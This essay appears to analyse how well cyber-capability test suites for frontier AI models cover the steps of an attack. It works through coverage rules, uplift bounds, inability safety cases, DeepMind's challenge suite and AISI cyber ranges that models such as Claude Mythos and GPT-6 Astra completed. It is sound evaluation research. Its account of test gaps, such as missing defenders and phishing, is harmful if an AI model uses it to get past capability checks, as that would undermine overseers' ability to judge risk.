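The totals for broad risks also include questions about what a model is willing to do. *Bench-2-CoP* counts 1,595 questions towards the risk of cyber offence, but 1,353 of them concern "lawlessness", a model's tendency to suggest or assist illegal acts. The same 1,353 questions also count towards the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without them and the questions on tool use, autonomy and power-seeking, the total for cyber offence falls back to 31.

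Even where the low counts are correct, they are evidence only about popular general benchmarks and can't show how well a developer's dedicated cyber or biological suite covers an attack. The researchers started from the benchmarks that five large developers had reported using and kept those they thought relevant to the EU's list. They left out coding benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. Their survey listed a benchmark from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but the final collection didn't include it. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialised tests, which are often confidential.

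### How much a correct match can show

Even a correct match may cover only a small part of a step. *BenchBrowser* is a search tool that takes a description of a skill, writes sample questions for it and looks for similar ones in existing benchmarks. It returned far fewer relevant examples when its developers changed a search from programming in Python to programming in Go. A model's score for "programming" may therefore mostly be a score for Python. Similarly, a suite could cover the step of breaking in with ten tasks on web servers and none on the industrial equipment that the attacker in the scenario wants to reach.

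Two relevant tests can also rank models differently. *BenchBrowser* found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on sentence-completion questions on the same subject. Webb's criterion requires at least one task per step. If the form of a test can change the ranking this much, one task is weak evidence, and a second task in a different form would be a useful check.

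A tool like this could help an auditor find candidate tasks, but it couldn't replace the reviewers. An automated judge rated about 89% of the top 20 results as relevant for broad topics and 84% for skills, but only 56% for specific practical applications, which attack steps probably resemble most. These figures also include partly relevant examples, and counting such examples as successes caused trouble for Webb's reviewers.

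Reviewers could also estimate how strong each match is. For each task, an auditor could ask how likely this attacker is to complete the step with help from a model that fails the task, and how likely with help from one that passes. This is a simpler question than the one Murray and colleagues' experts faced, which was to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. If the answers are 30% and 35%, the task is a poor test of the step, even if every reviewer calls it a match. If they are 30% and 80%, the task is much more useful. These answers would only be opinions, with few real attacks to check them against. But if the experts who know the step best expect a pass to make almost no difference, the builder should probably look for another task.

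### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built six tasks for the hypothetical data theft from the previous section and claims that they cover all six necessary steps. The table shows an auditor's decision on whether each task tests the step it is matched to.

| Task | Step credited | Problem | Match stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break into a realistic, up-to-date web server | Getting in | None | Yes |
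| 2. Respond to a request for a program that survives a restart, scored on whether the model refuses | Keeping access | Refusal test | No |
| 3. Answer multiple-choice questions about administrator accounts | Gaining administrator rights | Knowledge only | No |
| 4. Move to a second machine, with the password supplied and no defenders | Moving to the server | Far too easy | No |
| 5. Find and package customer records on a file server | Collecting the data (primary) | None | Yes |
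| 5. The same task | Sending the data out (secondary) | The task ends before any data leaves | No |
| 6. Send a file past a monitored firewall, with one attempt and no command line | Sending the data out | Weak tools | No |

The suite covers two of the six steps, or 33%, rather than the 100% the developer claimed. It fails the fifty percent rule even though each task is about the step the developer matched it to.

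Two of the problems are fairly easy to fix. The developer could score task 2 on whether the program works, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and could rerun task 6 with a command line and more attempts. That would bring coverage to four steps out of six, or 67%, without new tasks. Tasks 3 and 4 need replacing, and a realistic version of task 4 requires a network with defenders. If the developer stops after these two fixes, the suite will meet the fifty percent rule but have no valid test of gaining administrator rights or moving through the network.

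## When half the steps is enough and when one gap is fatal

Even after the two easy repairs, the data theft suite has no valid task for two of the six necessary steps. Whether that matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. The four valid tasks may be more than enough to show that the model can't carry out the theft by itself. But if a criminal group finds the two missing steps hard, those four tasks provide almost no evidence that the model wouldn't help that group.

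An attack fails if the attacker can't do a necessary step, however good they are at the others. A step missing from the test suite doesn't affect the attacker, but the tester won't know how well the model does that step. A tester who finds a necessary step the attacker can't do doesn't need to test the others. The danger comes when the suite has no task for the step the attacker can't do, as happened with the criminal group that couldn't move through a network unnoticed.

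### Four claims and the coverage they require

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, finds that most cyber thresholds take one of two forms. A model crosses the first kind if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. For each kind, a tester may want to show that a model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, which gives four possible claims.

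| Claim | Steps the suite has to cover | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the whole attack | Every necessary step | It passes all of them, preferably in one run |
| The model can't do the whole attack | One necessary step, with a thorough test | It fails |
| The model gives uplift | One step that the attacker finds hard | The attacker does clearly better with the model |
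| The model gives no material uplift | Every step that the attacker finds hard | The attacker does hardly any better at any of them |

None of these requirements is a percentage.

Meta, for example, has a threshold for automating the end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. To show that a model has crossed it, a tester needs a pass on every necessary step, and on at least one route wherever there are alternatives. Separate passes on each step aren't quite enough, because a model that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time completes all eight only 43% of the time, and less if an early mistake makes later steps harder. An end-to-end test avoids this problem. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports such a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The test covers every step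 in the simulations, but not any step they leave out.

A tester can show that a model can't carry out an attack by finding one necessary step that it can't do. Covering one step in eight would then be enough, even though Webb's rule would reject 12.5% coverage. But the conclusion would depend entirely on that one test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, ask how a tester can know that a suite has enough similar tasks, so that a model that fails them all would very likely fail others of the same type. The number of attempts also limits what a tester can conclude. If a model fails 40 out of 40 independent attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 7%.

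A developer who needs only one failure might also search for one. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of a false failure, in which the model can do the step but fails because of poor tools or instructions. If these errors are independent, a developer who tests eight steps and relies on whichever one the model fails has a 57% chance of finding at least one false failure. The tester should therefore name the deciding step before running any tests.

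One step can also be enough to show that a model gives uplift, but only if that step has room for improvement. If the attacker already succeeds at the step 90% of the time, perfect help raises the chance of success by only about a tenth. Gekker and colleagues advise testers to focus on capabilities that remove an attacker's bottlenecks, do the hardest parts of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. A bottleneck is a necessary step that a particular attacker is unlikely to complete without AI.

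The running example is software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites and might attack their own employer. They already know the site, so help with outside reconnaissance isn't critical, but they have no security training, so help with moving between machines while running malicious code is critical. Outsiders could face a different bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum warns that bottlenecks can occur at any stage of the kill chain.

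AI help with one step of an attack could in principle cause trouble at another. In Murray and colleagues' espionage scenario, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI of 2025 than with no AI. Language models made the estimates, and they predicted that AI tools would create friction and sometimes mislead skilled state hackers. The researchers think part of the decrease came from how those models handled uncertainty. Attackers who notice that a model is hindering them can stop using it for that step, so this is probably a minor objection to the uplift claim.

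### How much uplift a tester could miss

Showing that a model gives no material uplift is harder, because the model could help at any step the tester left out. The attacker's existing skill limits how much the model could help there, and therefore how much uplift the tester can miss. This limit follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities, although nobody appears to have published it as a standard for coverage.

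Let pᵢ be the attacker's chance of succeeding at step i without the model, given success at all the earlier steps. Let qᵢ be the same chance with the model. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so the attacker's overall chance is the product of the pᵢ without the model and the product of the qᵢ with it. Murray and colleagues combine steps in the same way. Dividing the second product by the first gives the uplift in the chance of success:

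uplift = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × … × (qₙ/pₙ)

The tests provide evidence about qᵢ only for the steps in the suite. But no chance can be higher than 1, so an untested step can multiply the attacker's overall chance by at most 1/pᵢ. All the untested steps together can add at most the product of these factors:

largest hidden uplift = product of 1/pᵢ over the untested steps

For example, an attack might have eight necessary steps. Without the model, the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of six steps, a 50% chance of completing another and a 2% chance of completing the hardest. Multiplying these chances gives a 0.53% chance of completing the attack. The table compares four test suites a tester could build.

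| Steps in the suite | Coverage | Fifty percent rule | Largest hidden uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the hardest | 88% | Met | 50 times |
| The six easy steps | 75% | Met | 100 times |
| The two hardest and two easy steps | 50% | Met | 1.5 times |
| The two hardest steps | 25% | Not met | 1.9 times |

A tester using the seven-step suite could find no uplift even if the model made the hardest step certain to succeed, which would raise the attacker's chance of success from 0.53% to 27%. The two-step suite falls far short of the fifty percent rule, but even the largest possible uplift on the steps it omits would less than double the attacker's chance. Testing half of the steps is therefore enough here if that half includes the hardest ones.

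Published estimates follow the same pattern. Murray and colleagues estimated how often a ransomware gang attacking small companies would succeed at each step without AI. Their list has 12 entries because it splits the final tactic, impact, into two. They estimated success rates of 85% or more for six entries: reconnaissance, resource development, discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Their estimates for the other six range from 30% to 80%.

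To save the experts' time, the researchers asked them how AI would change a step only if the step's success rate was below 85%. A test suite that covered only those steps would cover six of the 12, or 50%, and the steps it skipped could hide uplift of at most 1.7 times. A suite that covered the six easier steps instead would also have 50% coverage, but the steps it skipped could hide uplift of 31 times.

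These limits concern only the chance that an attack succeeds once it has started, so they leave out any increase in the number of attacks.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Suppose the tester does cover the hardest step of the eight-step attack and finds that the model doesn't help, so the attacker's chance at that step stays at 2%. The overall chance of success then can't exceed 2%, even if the model makes every other step certain. But 2% is still 3.8 times the original overall chance of 0.53%.

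If a threshold sets a maximum chance of success, one thorough test of the hardest step may be enough. If it compares the attacker's chances with and without the model, the tester has to cover more steps, until the untested ones could add little in total. Gekker and colleagues similarly distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from the AI system, from marginal risk, which is the increase over what other technology already allows, and point out that each requires different tests. OpenAI's High biological threshold is relative because it uses a 2021 baseline.

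A relative threshold also needs a number. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several frameworks describe the uplift of concern as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and developers have to judge what this means. An auditor can't say whether a possible 3.8-fold increase is acceptable until the developer has chosen a limit. With a twofold limit, the tester in this example could leave out all six easy steps if the model gave no help with the two hard ones. With a 1.5-fold limit, the tester would have to cover at least three of the easy steps as well.

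The percentages in the example are also for a single attempt. Murray and colleagues estimate that their ransomware gang makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). At 200 attempts, a 0.53% chance of success produces about one successful attack a year, and a 2% chance produces four. A low maximum is therefore less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. The model might also let the gang make more attempts in the same time, which is one reason to test for scaling separately.

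### Random halves and average scores

Testers may not know which steps an attacker finds hard. If they choose seven of 14 steps at random and the attacker has one bottleneck, they will miss it 50% of the time. With two bottlenecks, the chance of missing at least one is 77%, because the chance of covering both is only 7/14 × 6/13, or 23%. With three, the chance of missing at least one is 90%.

Real testers don't choose steps at random. Someone who first studies where attackers usually fail should do better than chance. Someone who builds the cheapest tasks first could do worse, because a step that is hard for attackers, such as getting past alert defenders, may also be expensive to simulate.

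The fifty percent rule treats all steps as interchangeable, so a test suite can make up for leaving out a hard step by including an easy one. In school testing, this is called compensatory scoring. A student who does badly on geometry can still pass a mathematics exam by doing well on algebra. Under conjunctive scoring, a candidate has to pass every part, as with a driving licence that requires both a written test and a road test. An attack is conjunctive for the attacker, because skill at copying files doesn't make up for failing to break in.

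Tests of AI models use both kinds of scoring. Gekker and colleagues describe how the Cybench benchmark can either credit a model only for completing a whole task or average its scores on the task's parts. They recommend the whole-task score for models that act alone and the average for models that help people with specific parts of an attack.

The average can be misleading even for that purpose. In the eight-step attack, suppose model A raises the success rate of the six easy steps from 90% to 100%, while model B raises only that of the hardest, from 2% to 50%. Averaged over all eight steps, A adds 7.5 percentage points and B adds 6, so A looks slightly more dangerous. But B makes the whole attack 25 times as likely to succeed, while A makes it only 1.9 times as likely. A whole-task score wouldn't reveal the danger either, because B can't complete the attack alone. The tester has to report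 each step separately and multiply the ratios of new to old success rates, or add their logarithms, as Murray and colleagues do when they divide uplift among its causes.

### The cyber inability case

Developers already use the claim that a model can't do something as an argument for releasing it. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one built on an "inability argument", the argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

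Their example concerns a person with some technical background but no security expertise. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The test uses two suites of hacking puzzles, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer sets a pass mark for each suite by estimating, or preferably measuring, how well people at both skill levels do without AI.

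The template requires that the model's "failure to perform above the threshold in either task suite" rule out this scenario. This could mean that failing one suite is enough or that the model has to fail both. If failing one is enough, this is an early form of the "cannot" claim. Someone who can't find a vulnerability has nothing to exploit, so one failure blocks the attack.

Failing just one of the two suites, discovery or exploitation, rules out uplift only if the person needs the model's help with both steps. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of devices may still lack a security patch four months after its release. Someone could pick a published vulnerability that many organisations haven't fixed and need help only with exploiting it. A model that failed the discovery suite but did well at exploitation would then give uplift. Since the developer's main claim is that the model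 gives no uplift, the safer reading is that it has to fail both suites.

Goemans and colleagues are strict about what counts as a failure. When testing for the threat from the most capable attackers, testers should give the model extra training on relevant examples, useful tools, and software that lets it act over many steps. They should keep improving these until more effort brings little gain, and have an independent reviewer check the records. Even then, a state might train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the testers can't match. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly on.

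The template's rule for choosing scenarios seems weaker. Developers must test at least the scenarios that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't enable those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely that there is another area of high concern. But an expert may need help with only one difficult step, and a model could be good at that step yet too unreliable to guide a beginner through a whole attack.

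In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) later examined how confident anyone can be in such an argument. They took a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought such high confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially in judgements about the future, but noted that the result might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim.

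A developer can use several arguments to show that a model can't carry out an attack. If the developer finds that the model fails at two necessary steps, the conclusion still holds if one of those findings is wrong. But to claim that the model provides no material uplift, the developer has to be right about every hard step.

Developers still rely on inability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two safety cases against misuse, one based on the model's inability and the other on stress tests of the safeguards. For the inability case, the developer decides at what level of capability misuse could occur and translates this into a score on a set of tasks. If that score is an average, it has the same weakness as the average that ranked model A above model B.

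An inability case can also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service. For AI, this would mean repeating the deciding test whenever better tools become available. The argument can also fail for a new model, as it did for Astra when OpenAI could no longer place it below the Critical cyber threshold.

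*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what a model could do. This is a problem for both the "cannot" claim and the claim of no material uplift, because both rely on the model failing tests.

### Other routes and bought steps

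When an OR gate joins several ways in, the "cannot" claim is much harder to support, because the tester has to show that the model fails at all of them. Suppose there are two ways in, and an attacker who can try both has a 2% chance with each, or about 4% overall. If the tester covers only one and finds no improvement, the model could still make the other certain to work, which would raise the chance of getting in by a factor of 25. The limit on hidden uplift still holds if the tester treats all the ways in as one step.

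Nobody can list attack routes that haven't been thought of yet, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could occur faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Attackers can also pay someone else to do a step. Murray and colleagues suggest that an exploit for a common business service might cost $10,000 to $50,000, and one of their nine scenarios concerns criminals who break into companies and sell the access. A group that can afford this has a high chance of getting in even if none of its members can hack. Testers should base pᵢ on what the attacker can buy as well as do. The higher pᵢ is, the less uplift the suite can miss by leaving out that step.

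Outsourcing is a bigger problem for the claim that a model cannot carry out an attack. If the model can't break in, the developer can say that it can't complete the attack alone. But an attacker who buys access to the target and uses the model for the remaining steps might succeed, so the developer can't say that an attacker with the model would fail.

The list of steps also has to extend beyond one criminal's part of the attack. In the scenario about selling access, the seller's work ends when the stolen passwords go on sale, but much of the harm comes when someone uses them. Murray and colleagues estimated that later attack only roughly, and suggest linking their scenarios in future.

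### Unknown chances and shared errors

The pᵢ are the least certain numbers in the calculation. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so Murray and colleagues had to combine incident data with expert opinion, and their ranges are wide. For example, they put the ransomware gang's chance of breaking in at 60%, with a range from 25% to 90%.

These ranges make the exact limits very uncertain. If every step is at the low end of its range, the gaps in the suite that covers the six harder steps could hide uplift of up to 3.4 times, rather than 1.7. For the suite that covers the six easier steps, the limit is nearly 1,800 times at the low end and 3.8 at the high end. The suite that covers the harder steps is still the better choice, because its highest limit (3.4) is below the other's lowest (3.8).

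If the attacker has no chance of completing a step without the model, 1/pᵢ is infinite, so there is no limit to how much the model could multiply the chance of success at that step. A tester can't leave out such a step, however many others the suite covers. Murray and colleagues face a related problem with attacks that don't happen yet, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium processing plant. The number of such attacks without AI is zero, so they can't express the effect of AI as a multiple of it.

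The formula allows for steps that affect one another, because the probability for each step assumes success at the earlier ones. Testing each step with a separate task may not measure these probabilities. A task on moving between machines might start with the model already inside a network where no alarm has gone off, whereas a real intruder might have set one off while breaking in. Murray and colleagues' model has a similar weakness, because it ignores partial failures that make later steps harder.

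Testing errors can also share a cause, such as poor tools that make the model fail at several steps. A second failure then adds less support for the "cannot" claim. If each of two failures has a 20% chance of being a testing error, both are errors only 4% of the time when the errors are independent, but could be 20% of the time when they share a cause. Using different tools or a different team for the second step would reduce this risk.

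When errors are shared across steps, the results behind a claim of no material uplift are more likely to all be correct. If the tester has 95% confidence in the result for each of six hard steps, the chance that all six are right is 74% if errors are independent and 95% if they are fully shared. But when errors are shared and the tester is wrong, the model may be giving undetected help at all six steps, and the uplifts from those steps multiply.

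## Auditing a cyber test suite

In March 2025, Google DeepMind described one of its cyber test suites in enough detail for an outsider to attempt an audit. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) complained that existing tests didn't systematically cover every phase of an attack, and tried to build a suite that did. They thought the main danger from AI was that it could make the most expensive parts of an attack much cheaper. They wanted to track the cost of attacks by pricing a basket of typical cyberattacks, as economists track inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods.

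### From 12,000 cases to 50 challenges

The framework has four stages. The tester chooses a basket of attacks, finds the bottlenecks in each, builds tests for those bottlenecks, and runs the tests to estimate how much a model would cut the cost of each attack.

To fill the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Attackers had asked for help with researching published vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malware, writing more persuasive emails for business fraud and finding sensitive documents in large collections. The researchers also used databases of past incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

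- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly intercepts communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which sends commands to a website's database through its input fields
- zero-day attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit.

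Some of these are whole attacks and others are closer to single steps. A state might use a zero-day vulnerability in an operation that goes through every stage of the Kill Chain, while SQL injection is one way to access a database.

The researchers looked for bottlenecks in two ways. They first used the security company Mandiant's detailed records of past attacks to list the hard parts of each type of attack. For phishing, these were gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it.

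They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take if a typical Google security expert repeated the attack without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

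| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

In the previous section, a bottleneck was a step the attacker would probably fail at. Here it is a costly step, because the survey assumes the attacker can complete every stage and only has to pay for it. A stage that takes a Google expert two days could stop a beginner completely, so the table is a poor guide to what a beginner needs help with.

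Gaps in coverage matter less for an attacker who can do every step, because the costs of the steps add up while their chances of success multiply. If a suite tests only weaponization, reconnaissance and actions on objectives, the four stages it skips make up about 28% of the cost on these averages, so it could miss a saving of no more than that, even if a model made those stages free. A suite that tested only those four stages could miss a saving of 72%. The first suite covers 43% of the stages and only weakly meets Webb's criterion, while the second covers 57% and passes.

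DeepMind's tests were 50 hacking challenges from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs. Because the challenges are private, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some challenges require the model to find and exploit a vulnerability in a single service or machine, some test whether it can operate without being detected, and some give it a broader goal in a simulated network.

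DeepMind ran the suite on Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate by skill was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for vulnerability exploitation. These scores are out of date, but the suite's design is still worth auditing.

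The researchers don't give the number of challenges for each skill, but it's possible to work it out. If each challenge belongs to one skill, only one split of the 50 fits both the percentages and the total of 11:

- operational security, 6 of 15
- malware development, 3 of 10
- reconnaissance, 1 of 9
- vulnerability exploitation, 1 of 16.

The reconnaissance score would then be based on one success in nine challenges, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 48%.

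The model also had only 30 commands for each challenge, so its failures are weak evidence that it couldn't do a step.

### Applying the fifty percent rule

Rodriguez and colleagues list the techniques the suite covers under the seven stages of the Kill Chain. The list has 32 entries: five for reconnaissance, eight for exploitation, three for installation and four for each of the other stages. Every stage has at least one entry, so the suite covers 100% of the stages, and Webb's rule requires only 50%.

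The entries are also well balanced across the seven stages. Their differences from an even split add up to 0.241, which gives a balance index of 0.88, above Webb's minimum of 0.7.

However, these entries are techniques, whereas Webb counts test items. Nobody outside the project can tell which challenges, or how many, test each technique. The index could be 0.88 for the list and much lower for the suite if, for example, 30 of the 50 challenges were about exploitation. An auditor also can't check any of the matches, and the six-task suite in the earlier example lost most of its coverage in that check.

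The list also seems to leave out part of the suite. The model did best on challenges about avoiding detection, but no listed technique is specifically about that.

The 100% also combines seven types of attack, each of which should have its own percentage. Separate percentages matter a lot for phishing, the first of the seven, because no technique on the list covers it. The four entries under delivery include cross-site scripting and man-in-the-middle attacks, but none involves getting a person to open an attachment or follow a link. Denial of service has no technique of its own either. All four entries under the last stage, actions on objectives, are ways of getting data out, so no test would cover the damage a ransomware attack does.

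A lenient auditor could pass the suite even for phishing alone. Its challenges on gathering information and writing malware roughly match two of the three phishing bottlenecks, or 67% coverage. The suite does not test the step that involves the victim.

### Whether the phishing gap matters

The gap would be harmless if DeepMind only wanted to show that a model gives attackers some uplift. If the claim is that a model can't carry out an attack alone, the gap matters only if the attacker could phish an employee instead of exploiting software.

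The gap matters most for a claim of no material uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues come close to making one when they judge that the model lacked the skills to enable "breakthrough capabilities for threat actors". That may well have been true of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did badly on almost all the difficult tasks. But a model can help a fraudster write a convincing email without being able to exploit software. The researchers' own catalogue included attackers using AI to write more persuasive fraudulent messages, so they had evidence of demand for the skill they left out.

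In the paper's defense, delivery made up only 8% of the average cost in its survey, which suggests that phishing is cheap for a skilled attacker. This is a fair point about states and large criminal gangs, but it's less convincing for amateurs, or for attacks in which the email has to fool one particular well-trained person. The paper's heat map of possible cost reductions also has a row for phishing, although readers can't trace any phishing estimate back to a phishing test.

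### A 32-step range

An end-to-end test avoids some of these problems because the model has to do the steps in order and make them work together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

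The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones and include reconnaissance, exploitation, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack chain, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, exactly half.

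That half is unrelated to Webb's, because coverage doesn't depend on the model's score and the range includes all 32 steps. But a run that ends after 16 steps provides no evidence about the last 15, which the model never attempted.

The average can also obscure the most important result, which is that Mythos Preview sometimes took over the network and Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, which looks like a moderate improvement. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

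### Finished and unfinished runs

A finished run shows that the model can get through the whole chain without a person correcting it. Over 32 independent steps, a model that completes each step 96% of the time finishes about 27% of its runs, and one that completes each step 98% of the time finishes about 52%. Distinguishing 96% from 98% with a suite of separate tasks would take many attempts, but the difference is obvious on the range.

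Testing tasks separately also gives the model whatever it needs to begin each step. In a full run, it might have to find a password itself, remember where to use it and fix any problems it caused along the way. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark description from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately leads people to underestimate the risk. But if a model can do the individual tasks and not the full sequence, separate tests seem more likely to overstate the risk.

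An unfinished run is much harder to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. If it lacked the skill, a human expert might get it past the obstacle and let it continue, but if it had trouble sustaining a long plan, it would probably get stuck again soon.

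AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", shows how failing an early step can leave later steps untested. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

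One remedy is to start some runs partway through the attack, with the earlier steps already done. If Opus 4.6 usually stops at step 17, the tester could start it at step 18 and see how far it gets. These runs matter most for measuring uplift, because a person who can do step 17 could complete it and hand the rest back to the model.

### What the ranges leave out

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. These rates are rough because each is based on only ten attempts. Three successes in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

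Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test phishing or any other way in. They also have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, calls for tests with active defenders.

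The criminal group in the first section could already break in but always got caught moving through the network. The Last Ones has several steps that require the model to move from machine to machine, but nobody is watching, so it doesn't have to avoid detection. A pass therefore wouldn't show that the model could help this group overcome its bottleneck.

AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and, unlike in The Last Ones, didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

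AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11. Twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 78%. A successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168.

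A range without a planted route also has no list of steps, so an auditor can't calculate its coverage in advance. This doesn't matter when a model succeeds, because it must have completed every step required by the route it took. When a model fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, no step count shows how far it got, so the tester would have to work out from the record of the run which steps it attempted.

The auditor should also read the records of successful runs. A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they could skip a stage of the attack. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would separately measure a model's ability to get in and what it can do afterwards.

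Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes other gaps in the test. The range had automated protection but no security team or incident response. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A test against such a team is still needed to judge whether a model would help a criminal group that keeps getting caught.

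### The evidence for Astra's Critical level

When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level in September 2026, it relied on the two-step route to that level, which consists of finding unknown vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives most of the evidence. OpenAI tested the model itself and also had Irregular test it. The table shows the main results by skill.

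| Skill | Test | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system | Working exploits for both |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Exploiting known flaws | ExploitBench | 100% |
| Analysing software without its source code | SRE-Bench | 99.2% within four attempts |
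| Carrying out multi-stage operations | CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 59% average success |
| Attacking simulated networks | Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | 100% average success |
| Avoiding detection | Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | 52% average success |
| Phishing, command and control, getting data out | No separate score | None |

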